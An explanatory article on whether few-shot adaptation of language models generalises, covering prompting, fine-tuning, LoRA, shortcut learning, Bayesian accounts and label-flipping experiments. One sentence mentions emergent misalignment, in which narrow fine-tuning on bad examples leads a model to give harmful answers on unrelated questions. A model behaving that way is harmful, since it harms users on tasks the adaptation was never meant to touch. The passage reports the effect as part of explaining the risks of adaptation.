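# Does Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Models Generalise Beyond Its Examples?

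## What is few-shot adaptation, and what would count as generalising?

Few-shot adaptation fits a general AI model to a new task using a small number of examples, usually between two and a few hundred. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with the desired output. An office that wants its email sorted might show a model a dozen emails, each labelled with the right folder, and then let it sort the rest. A dozen demonstrations cover very little of what arrives in a year, so the method's usefulness depends on how the model sorts emails it wasn't shown. Here, generalising means sorting them as the office wants, but the term has more than one meaning.

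### The model before adaptation

A handful of examples can be enough only because the model has already been pretrained. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that turn an input into an output. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from smaller collections such as books and Wikipedia. Although nobody had labelled this text for particular tasks, the trained model could translate, answer trivia questions and do some arithmetic. Adaptation draws on abilities of this kind.

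### Demonstrations in the prompt

In-context learning is the lighter way to adapt such a model. The user writes the demonstrations into the prompt (the text the model receives), adds the new input at the end and lets the model continue. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* with a word puzzle from the GPT-3 paper. The prompt contains solved examples such as "yfrogg = froggy" and "plesim = simple" and ends with "astedro =", which the model should complete with "roasted".

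Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, give a general form for in-context learning. Let the context C consist of k demonstrations, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), and optionally a written instruction. For a new input x, the model gives every candidate answer y a score f(y, C, x) and predicts the one with the highest score. The demonstrations affect the prediction only through C. The weights don't change, so deleting C restores the original model.

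Earlier work had tried in-context learning with poor results, and GPT-3 made it prominent. Brown and colleagues tested the model with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as fitted into its window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which a previous model had scored 4%, GPT-3 scored 14.6% with no demonstrations, 23.0% with one and 29.9% with many. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, its score fell from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 72.5% with one in a fill-in-the-blank format, but rose to 86.4% with a full set. Brown and colleagues guess that the model needs several examples to recognise the pattern.

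They reserved the term "few-shot" for prompting. Other researchers also use it for further training on small sets of examples, as Liu and colleagues do in their title.

### Further training on the demonstrations

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the demonstrations. Each step adjusts the weights to make the desired output y more probable given the input x. According to Brown and colleagues, a typical set in 2020 held thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Much smaller sets are now common. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples, mentions improvements at 50 to 100 and recommends starting with 50 good ones.

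Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each task needs its own complete copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), short for low-rank adaptation, trains and stores far fewer numbers for each task. The weights of one layer form a matrix W₀ with d rows and m columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × m), so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged, and training changes only A and B. In GPT-3, d and m can both be 12,288. With r = 4, W₀ then has about 151 million entries, while A and B together have about 98,000.

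For GPT-3, this shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

Training only A and B seems to lose little performance when the dataset is small. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets in experiments with the openly available Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded what A and B could hold, which is unlikely with a few hundred demonstrations. In some settings it also fell behind when each training step used a large batch of examples. This happened even on a 10,000-example subset that the company calls small, though both methods did best there with small batches.

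### What each method costs, and why organisations use them

In-context learning needs no training run, but the model has to process the demonstrations again for every prediction. Liu and colleagues estimate that k demonstrations multiply the computation by roughly k + 1, so 32 demonstrations require about 33 times as much computation as none. A provider can reduce this by storing and reusing the intermediate results for the fixed part of the prompt, but storing them takes memory. For GPT-3, the results for 32 demonstrations of 512 tokens each would have filled 144 gigabytes. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) points out that the size of the prompt window and the memory of the hardware also limit the number of demonstrations.

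A very short prompt often gives most of the benefit. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) tests LLaMA2 on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to verify. Accuracy was 59.3% with no demonstrations and 74.6% with one, which added 33 tokens to the prompt. Eight demonstrations did slightly worse than one, while sixteen raised accuracy to 77.2% but added 461 tokens.

With fine-tuning, the organisation instead pays once for training, and its prompts can then be short. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators (the specialised chips that run these models) as using the model does, whereas LoRA needs only slightly more than use. One server can also hold many LoRA add-ons in memory and serve many customers from the same base model.

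Whether prompting or fine-tuning is more accurate depends heavily on the number of examples. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 23 reasoning tasks, using the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma-2, an open model from Google. With 30 examples per task, prompting averaged 64.6% and fine-tuning 62.6%. With about 150, prompting stayed about the same, at 64.2%, while fine-tuning rose to 72.6%. The most accurate method combined the two by fine-tuning the model on prompts that contained demonstrations. It averaged 72.3% with 30 examples and 81.8% with about 150.

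Organisations have practical reasons to use both. Labelled examples are scarce, and a prompt is plain text that a claims manager can read and edit. Dong and colleagues list that advantage first, but they also warn that results shift with the choice, order and format of the demonstrations. Companies tend to fine-tune for narrow, repetitive work. OpenAI recommends fine-tuning for classification, for output in a fixed format and for correcting a model that keeps failing to follow an instruction. It also describes how to train a small, cheap model on a large model's answers.

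OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning, however. According to *Deprecations*, the company's list of retirement dates, it closed the service to new organisations on May 7, 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Models with downloadable weights, such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen, can still be fine-tuned. But some OpenAI customers will have to repeat the adaptation on a different model, which may learn something different from the same demonstrations.

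### A travel insurer's six messages

Suppose that a travel insurer wants a model to pick out the messages that staff must answer at once. It supplies six demonstrations.

| Message | How it arrived | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "hi, um, my husband's collapsed at the hotel, the ambulance is on its way" | Phone transcript | URGENT |
| "yeah hello, she's broken her leg and they want to operate tonight" | Phone transcript | URGENT |
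| "so I think it's an allergic reaction, my, my throat's closing up" | Phone transcript | URGENT |
| "I have cancelled my trip to Lisbon and would like my premium back." | Web form | ROUTINE |
| "You charged my card twice. Please refund the second payment." | Web form | ROUTINE |
| "I bought the wrong policy by mistake. Can I have a refund?" | Web form | ROUTINE |

The insurer wants the model to label a message urgent if it reports a medical emergency. This is the intended rule, the one that the person who chose the examples wanted the model to follow. But labelling a message urgent if it is a phone transcript also gives the right answer for all six messages in the table. The examples are underspecified because both rules fit them.

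A seventh message comes in through the web form: "My father has chest pains and we cannot find a hospital. Please call me." It is URGENT under the intended rule but ROUTINE under the phone rule, which would leave it waiting in the queue with the refund requests. A refund request made by phone would also distinguish the two rules, but there the phone rule's error would be a false alarm, which is less serious.

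The phone rule is a shortcut, meaning an unintended rule that gives the right output on the examples but not on all the cases that matter. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes a toy case with the same structure. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use location rather than shape. Nothing in the training pictures indicated which of the two the researchers wanted it to use.

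Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from cruder mistakes. A network that has only memorised its training pictures fails on any new picture, so an ordinary test exposes it. A network that has learned a shortcut passes that test, because the shortcut works on everything that resembles the training data. They cite a medical system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The phone rule similarly sorts messages by where they came from.

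These networks learned only from their training pictures. A large language model has already been pretrained and has presumably learned something about what "urgent" usually means, so the star-and-moon result does not establish what it would do with the six messages.

A shortcut causes harm under distribution shift, when later inputs differ in kind from those in the examples. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 messages a month: 900 typed refund requests and 100 emergencies, 95 of them by phone and five typed. A model that follows the phone rule gets 995 right, an accuracy of 99.5%. Then the insurer launches an app, and 60 of the 100 emergencies arrive as typed text, though the intended rule is unchanged. Accuracy falls only to 94%, but the model now misses 60 emergencies a month instead of five.

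### Three things that "generalises" can mean

When a vendor says that an adapted model generalises, it may mean that the model handles new inputs of the same kind as the examples. For the insurer, these are more phoned-in emergencies and more typed refund requests. The usual test is to set some examples aside before adaptation and score the model on them afterwards. OpenAI advises customers to do this and to make sure that the set-aside examples have roughly the same diversity as the training ones. Bornschein and colleagues also measured accuracy this way, holding back 100 examples of each task for testing. The test catches a model that has memorised its examples or learned nothing from them, but if every set-aside emergency is also a phone transcript, a model that uses the phone rule will still get full marks.

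A stronger claim is that the model handles new kinds of input under the same rule. Examples include the typed message about chest pains, an emergency reported in Portuguese, and one reported by a doctor on a patient's behalf. No random split of the original examples can test this claim, so someone has to work out how later inputs might differ and collect or write cases for them. No model handles every conceivable input, so the claim is meaningful only once the insurer has said which kinds of message it expects.

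Generalisation can also refer to behaviour outside the task, which adaptation should leave unchanged. The insurer's model may also draft letters and answer questions about policies, and adapting it with six or sixty labelled messages should not affect that work. With in-context learning, any side effect disappears when the demonstrations are removed from the prompt. Fine-tuning is riskier because it changes weights that the model uses for everything. OpenAI checks each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, including hate, violence and instructions for self-harm, and blocks it if too many answers fail. These checks would catch some cases of emergent misalignment, in which a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful answers on unrelated questions. They would not detect that the model had become worse at writing letters, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations.

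### Learning too little and changing too much

An adapted model can therefore fail in two opposite ways. It can learn less than the intended rule from the demonstrations, such as only the output format or a shortcut like the phone rule. It can also change too much, altering its behaviour on tasks the adaptation was not meant to affect.

Fixing one of these failures may worsen the other. Training for longer, or training more of the weights, makes the demonstrations affect the model's behaviour more, both on the task and elsewhere. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, and found that LoRA learned less of the new material but forgot less of what the model could already do. The smaller datasets in the study held about 100,000 pairs of prompts and responses, so the size of the effect may differ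 with fifty examples. A model can also have both failures at once. The insurer's model could keep sorting messages by whether they came by phone, and also begin to answer customers' ordinary questions with the single word ROUTINE.

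## How do a few examples tell a model what to do?

Six labelled messages are too few to teach anyone from scratch what a medical emergency is. An influential explanation of in-context learning is that the model already learned to do many tasks during pretraining, and the examples indicate which one to do now.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with nationalities. The prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nothing in the prompt mentions Poland. Pretraining text includes many short biographies that give a nationality after a name, and the two complete lines resemble parts of them.

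### Inference over tasks

The account is Bayesian, which means that it weighs each possible task by how probable it was beforehand and by how well it fits the demonstrations. Let D be the demonstrations, x the new input, y a possible answer and t a possible task. The prediction is then

p(y | x, D) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) · p(t | D),

where

p(t | D) ∝ p(t) · p(D | t).

The term p(y | x, t) is the probability of answer y if the task is t. For example, after "Marie Curie was", "Polish" is probable if the task is to give nationalities, and "a physicist" if it is to give occupations. The term p(t | D) is the probability of the task given the demonstrations. The prediction is an average over all tasks, weighted by p(t | D), so more probable tasks count more.

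The second line shows where the weights come from. The prior, p(t), is the probability of the task before any demonstrations, and in this account it reflects how common that kind of text was in pretraining. The likelihood, p(D | t), is how probable the demonstrations would be if t were the task. For example, "Albert Einstein was German" is more probable if the task is to list nationalities than if it is to list occupations. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the weights still have to be scaled to add up to one.

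If the demonstrations are independent of one another given the task, the likelihood is a product with one factor per demonstration. Comparing two tasks, t₁ and t₂, then gives

p(t₁ | D) / p(t₂ | D) = [p(t₁) / p(t₂)] · Πᵢ [p(xᵢ, yᵢ | t₁) / p(xᵢ, yᵢ | t₂)].

Each demonstration multiplies the odds against a task that fits badly, so that task's weight shrinks exponentially. If pretraining has put most of the weight on a few plausible tasks, the model needs fewer demonstrations because it only has to choose among those. Even a long list of candidates need not require many examples. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a result by Jeon and colleagues in which the error with N possible tasks is at most about log(N) divided by the length of the context, so squaring N only doubles the limit.

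The prior can also favour the wrong task, in which case the model needs more demonstrations to identify the right one. If two tasks fit the demonstrations equally well, as the insurer's two rules do, the product equals one and the choice between them depends only on the prior.

### Why a text predictor would behave this way

Xie and colleagues argue that language models learn this calculation, which nobody programs into them, because documents are coherent. A biography stays a biography from one sentence to the next, so to predict the next word well, a model must work out from the earlier sentences what kind of document it is reading. The model then applies the same ability to a prompt.

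A few-shot prompt, however, joins examples that would rarely appear together in ordinary text. In a biography, "German" might come before "physicist", but hardly ever before "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can work despite these unnatural joins, at least in a simplified world where each pretraining document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and produces a token at each step. A hidden "concept", their word for the task in the formula, sets the probabilities of moving between states. The proof assumes that the language model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of those in pretraining.

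In this setting, the tokens inside each example provide evidence about the concept, while the joins between examples introduce error. If the evidence per example outweighs the error for every other concept, the weight on those concepts falls to zero as the number of examples goes to infinity, and the predictions become as accurate as possible. Longer examples contain more evidence. Both the inputs and the labels therefore help identify the task.

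Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When they pretrained a network on a single concept, extra examples no longer helped. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from pretraining. The formula implies the same, because a task with a prior of zero can never gain weight.

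Other results fit the formula less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although the product above is the same in any order. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added, much as GPT-3's score on LAMBADA dipped with one demonstration. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unusual structure interferes with prediction at first. Their networks therefore only approximated the Bayesian calculation.

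### Identifying a task or learning one

A guarantee for infinitely many examples is of little use to an insurer with six. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved a version for finite numbers. They also treat pretraining text as a mixture of tasks, but they allow many more kinds of mixture and a model that has learned the mixture imperfectly. Their main assumptions are these:

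- Every task makes up at least some minimum share of the mixture.
- Under every task, any token has at least some minimum probability at any point.
- Given the task, the text before a line break is nearly independent of the text after it.
- The tasks differ from one another by more than a certain amount, and the best answer is clearly more probable than the alternatives.

Under these assumptions, the likelihood of each rival task relative to the true one shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The result holds even with randomly flipped labels in the prompt, because the label is only the last token of each example. The other tokens still point to the right task, and the minimum probability limits how much a wrong label can count against that task. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning here is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

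The theorem does not cover the choice between the insurer's two rules, though. Both rules apply to the same messages and differ only in the label. Because every token has a minimum probability, one differing token cannot separate two tasks as much as the theorem requires. The theorem does apply to distinguishing insurance messages from film reviews, for example, where the inputs differ. Wies and colleagues also leave open what happens with tasks that were not in pretraining.

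In task recognition, a model uses the examples to identify a task it already knew from pretraining. In task learning, it learns an input-output mapping from the examples that it did not already favour. If the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, changing the labels in the examples can show whether a model relies on task recognition or task learning.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Answers from recognition alone | Answers from learning alone |
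| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Random | Correct | Guesses |
| Flipped (good reviews marked negative) | Correct | Reversed |
| Unrelated words ("foo" for negative, "bar" for positive) | Guesses | "foo" and "bar" in the right places |

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the random-label test on six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used each model both to predict the label from the input (the direct method) and to find the label that made the input most probable (the channel method). The 26 datasets covered classification and multiple-choice tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate-speech detection and question answering, but they tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Each prompt normally had 16 demonstrations.

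Random labels lowered scores surprisingly little, by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In follow-up tests on nine of the datasets, even prompts in which every label was wrong did better than prompts with no demonstrations.

Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the demonstrations to find out what was helping. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method. When they removed the labels or the inputs, so that the prompt no longer showed pairs, scores were close to or below those with no demonstrations. The examples showed the model what the inputs looked like, which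 answers were available and how to lay them out. The rule connecting inputs to answers came mostly from pretraining. Min and colleagues warn that in-context learning may therefore fail on tasks whose rule the model has not already learned.

The losses behind these averages varied widely. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. MetaICL, a model given extra training on prompts full of demonstrations, lost less than one point. Min and colleagues suspect that this training encouraged the model to use the easiest features of the demonstrations, such as their format, and to ignore the rest.

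Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the conclusion that labels hardly matter. They tested models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on nine tasks, measuring both accuracy and the probability that each model gave to the correct answer. Accuracy alone can miss the effect of random labels, because a model can become much less sure of an answer and still choose it. Where a model could do a task at all, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. For the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2, random labels lowered the average log-likelihood of the correct label by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics. With natural logarithms, these drops multiply the correct label's typical probability by about 0.60 and 0.45.

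Kossen and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the design of Min and colleagues' experiment. Random labels lower accuracy more with more demonstrations and in larger models. Min and colleagues mostly used 16 demonstrations, and GPT-3 was their only model with more than 20 billion weights. On some tasks, the models were probably close to chance even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

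A further test by Kossen and colleagues gives more direct evidence of task learning. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who wrote each one. The models may have learned what authorship identification is during pretraining, but they couldn't have learned these two people's writing styles then, so recognition alone cannot explain why all but one of the models did better than chance. Larger LLaMA-2 models also did better than smaller ones.

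### Flipped labels

Unlike random labels, flipped labels give a model a consistent rule to learn, but one that contradicts its pretraining. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations per class and reversed a growing share of the labels. They scored the answers against the original, correct labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly when every label was reversed would score 0%.

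The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label in its examples was flipped. Guessing would be expected to score 50%, so the model had largely adopted the reversed rule. Small models' scores barely changed. The original GPT-3 models' scores fell only to chance, which suggests that flipped labels disrupted what they had learned in pretraining without replacing it.

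The researchers also used unrelated words as labels, such as "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, much less than small ones did. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored at about chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights, and well above chance with 540 billion.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning unrelated labels but worse at following flipped ones. With flipped labels, the instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance when scored against the correct labels, whereas ordinary PaLM went as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens both learning from the examples and reliance on what words normally mean, but strengthens that reliance more.

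Kossen and colleagues again found a less clear division between small and large models. Smaller models also responded to flipped labels, and large models did not fully overcome their pretraining. Accuracy on the reversed rule rose above chance, but the models stayed less certain than with normal labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the model in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped at first but then made no difference.

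This plateau is a problem for the strict Bayesian account. If the reversed task has any prior probability, enough consistent examples should eventually outweigh the model's preference for the normal task. The prompt window limited how many examples Kossen and colleagues could add, but the trend gave little reason to expect the plateau to end. They also showed models equal numbers of normal and flipped examples in different orders. The models tended to follow whichever rule came later in the prompt, although the Bayesian formula would give both sets equal weight.

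The models in these label experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and their scores and trends cannot simply be applied to current systems. Greater size made models more likely to follow flipped labels, but instruction tuning made them less likely to, and today's commercial models are both large and heavily instruction-tuned. Kossen and colleagues also did not test models trained on human ratings of their answers, as chat assistants usually are.

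### Induction heads and function vectors

Other researchers have looked inside the network for the parts responsible. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that contains attention heads. At each token, an attention head selects earlier tokens and brings forward information from them. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trace two mechanisms through the earlier literature.

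When a token A appears again in a text, an induction head finds the earlier A and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022) identified these heads and proposed that they underlie in-context learning.

A function vector is a list of numbers in the model's internal state that represents the task, such as "translate into German". Certain attention heads build it from the examples, and later parts of the network apply it to the new input.

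The prompt "cat Katze owl Eule dog Eule horse Pferd dog" lists English words followed by their German translations, except that the first "dog" is wrongly followed by "Eule" (owl). An induction head finds the earlier "dog" and copies the word after it, which gives "Eule". A function vector for translation gives "Hund", the correct word. If the final word were "bird", an induction head of this simple kind would have nothing to copy, because "bird" has not appeared before, but the function vector would still give "Vogel".

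Real models contain many heads of both kinds, so we cannot tell from these definitions which answer a given model would choose. The contrast is also less sharp than the example suggests. Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads can match tokens that are merely similar, which allows a crude form of analogy. According to Niu and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the heads that build function vectors develop out of induction heads during pretraining, and that these later heads drive in-context learning more than induction heads do.

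For the insurer, copying would be enough to label an exact repeat of an old message, but labelling a message that nobody has sent before requires something that works more like a function vector.

### Recalled data or a general procedure

A model might do well on a public dataset simply because it saw the test questions during pretraining. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, using GPT-4 and four well-known datasets. They gave the model the first part of each dataset item and asked for the rest. For instance, GPT-4 completed "How many cubic feet of space does a" with "gallon of water occupy?", exactly as in the dataset. They counted exact and nearly exact completions as memorised.

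GPT-4 reproduced much more of this material when given demonstrations. In the set-up closest to an ordinary prompt, it reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items with no demonstrations, depending on the dataset, 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50, and 24% to 75% with 100 or 200. The labels contributed little, since text fragments from other items in the same dataset produced most of the effect on their own.

Golchin and colleagues then compared memorisation with task accuracy as the number of demonstrations changed. The two were strongly correlated on three datasets (0.88, 0.91 and 1.00), but the correlation on the fourth was −0.30. GPT-4 was also more accurate on memorised items than on others at almost every prompt size.

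These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because the study used only five prompt sizes, and adding demonstrations could raise both accuracy and recall without one causing the other. The researchers also deliberately chose datasets that were in GPT-4's training data, so the percentages do not show how common the problem is. Still, the study shows that a high score on a public dataset may partly reflect recall. That objection does not apply to the private messages Kossen and colleagues used.

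Niu and colleagues tested models on tasks built from random tokens. In the simplest task, the prompt contained a random sequence, then some filler, then the same sequence without its last token, which the model had to supply. Models in the open Pythia family with at least 410 million weights supplied the right token in 93% to 100% of cases, and Llama 3 models from 2024 did so almost every time. Such sequences are very unlikely to have occurred in pretraining, so the models must have been using the pattern in the prompt.

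But Niu and colleagues found that models continued repeated patterns less accurately when the tokens were rarer, with correlations of around −0.7 in several of the larger Pythia models. Olsson and colleagues had claimed that models could continue such patterns whatever the tokens were. Niu and colleagues estimated rarity from a token's position in the model's vocabulary, where common tokens tend to come first. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training and then persisted. A symbolic procedure would show no such gap, because it would copy every token by the same rule.

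Small changes to the task also greatly reduced accuracy. When Niu and colleagues inserted ten random tokens into each copy of a ten-token pattern, the accuracy of the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. In another task, the demonstrations indicated which position the model should pick from in a list of four words. The model was correct 90.1% of the time when the target was the fourth word but only 22.4% when it was the second, slightly worse than choosing at random.

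The two studies are compatible, as Niu and colleagues point out. A model can recall some benchmark questions and also follow patterns it has never encountered. Their evidence places in-context learning between memorisation and a general algorithm, because it works on new material but less reliably when that material is unlike the pretraining data.

One of their tasks resembles the insurer's problem. Each input was a string of random tokens, and its label depended on which of two key tokens it contained. The largest Pythia model chose the right label 99.4% of the time when the strings had no irrelevant tokens, but 66.9% of the time when each had ten. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 dropped from 100% to 71.8%. The insurer's messages also mix words that indicate an emergency with words that do not affect the label, but the model already has some knowledge of what "collapsed" means.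 With random tokens, it could learn which ones mattered only from the demonstrations.

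## What in pretraining decides between learning the rule and copying the pattern?

In the Bayesian account, the prior from pretraining determines which rule a model follows when several fit the demonstrations equally well, and the model cannot infer a task that has zero prior probability. Researchers have examined both points by training small transformers from scratch, which lets them control exactly which tasks appear in pretraining.

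### The number of training tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind, using linear regression. Each task is a list of eight weights, w. Each input x is a list of eight numbers, and the output is their weighted sum plus noise, y = w·x + ε. A prompt contains up to 16 input-output pairs from one task, and the transformer predicts each output from the pairs before it. The researchers pretrained a transformer only on M randomly drawn tasks, then tested it on new ones.

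They compared its predictions with those of two known methods. The memorising method considers only the M pretraining tasks and averages them according to how well each fits the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ / 2σ²).

Here Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the Bayesian average with an equal prior on each of the M tasks and a prior of zero on everything else. The general method, ridge regression, calculates the weights from the examples, with a mild preference for small ones:

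ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix. The memorising method gives the lowest possible error on the M pretraining tasks, and ridge regression gives the lowest possible error on new ones.

With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by training for longer, on more data from the same tasks. This extra training made the transformer less like ridge regression just below the threshold and more like it above.

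Above the threshold, the transformer solved tasks that had a prior of zero, which the Bayesian account rules out. It also had a higher error on its training tasks than the memorising method would have. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process discourages memorisation. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, lowered the threshold. Making a very small transformer deeper or wider raised it, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the same kind of transition occurs when the pretraining tasks have more structure, and that it does not depend on which tasks are used for testing.

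### How different the training tasks are

Raventós and colleagues drew the new tasks from the same distribution as the old ones, but an organisation's task may be unlike anything in pretraining. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) addresses that case by training a transformer on tasks from one region of the task space and testing it on tasks outside that region.

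Goddard and colleagues used lists of ten weights as tasks, scaled so that each list is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The angle between two points measures how similar the tasks are. At 0° the tasks are identical, and at 180° every weight has the opposite sign. The training tasks came from a cap, the part of the surface within an angle φ of a fixed point. They trained 12 transformers, one for each φ from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere) in steps of 15°. They gave each transformer 50 examples per prompt and tested it on narrow bands of tasks at increasing distances from the centre of the cap.

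For caps smaller than about 120°, the transformers handled new tasks inside the cap but did worse outside it. At about 120° and above, they performed similarly well over the whole sphere. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the transition moved to about 135°.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so these transformers had trained on most of the space. In three dimensions it covers only 75%, and Goddard and colleagues found the transition at about the same angle. The most distant test tasks were also far from the training ones, at least 55° beyond the edge of a 120° cap. A Bayesian method limited to the cap could do no better than pick the closest task on that edge. The transformers did better than this, and those trained on caps of 45° or more already showed some ability to solve tasks outside them.

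Specialising also helped when prompts contained few examples. Transformers trained on caps of up to about 90° were then more accurate inside the cap than ordinary least squares, a general method with no prior. Their strong prior made up for the missing examples inside the cap but made them less accurate outside it.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 more transformers, varying both the size of the cap and the number of tasks in it, from 4 to 2,048. With too few tasks, the transformers failed on new tasks both inside and outside the cap. With many similar tasks, they succeeded only inside it, and they needed many varied tasks to succeed outside it as well. Varying the network's depth from two to ten layers did not move the 120° transition. The researchers found comparable transitions in a classification task and in simple nonlinear functions, at angles between 60° and 135°.

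Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, give a partial explanation. They studied a simplified one-layer transformer and proved what happens as prompts become very long. The model can solve any task that is a weighted combination of the training tasks, including combinations that never occurred in training. For tasks that tilt away from those combinations by an angle θ, the expected squared error is

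q sin²(θ) + σ²,

where q is the number of independent directions that the training tasks cover. If every training task ignored the last five of ten inputs, for example, the model would go on ignoring them, however many examples showed that they mattered. Small GPT-2-style transformers behaved in the same way in experiments.

This result is consistent with other researchers' finding, cited by Goddard and colleagues, that transformers could not learn tasks at right angles to all their training tasks. It does not explain the transition at 120°, because transformers trained on a 15° cap failed outside it even though the tasks in that cap can be combined to produce any task on the sphere.

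### Training tasks that contain a shortcut

These regression tasks contain no shortcut. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) used photographs of land birds and water birds, where the background offers a shortcut because it usually matches the bird. They trained a transformer to label a photograph after up to 512 labelled examples. The background did not match the bird in 10% of the examples of each class.

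With ordinary training, the transformer stored the single task in its weights and ignored the examples. It was noticeably less accurate when the background was misleading, and on its worst combination of bird and background, it was no more accurate after 512 examples than after two. The researchers then scrambled the numbers that represented the pictures, using a different order for each prompt. This turned one task into a great many, so the transformer had to use the examples to identify the current one. The accuracy gap between matching and misleading backgrounds shrank to about five percentage points.

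They also tried to train the model not to rely on backgrounds by choosing test pictures in which the background no longer predicted the bird. The resulting transformer had apparently learned to ignore this particular kind of background rather than to look for shortcuts in general. When the researchers asked it to classify the backgrounds instead of the birds, it was right only 54.4% of the time. When they added a much stronger background signal, it scored 100% on matching pictures and 0% on misleading ones.

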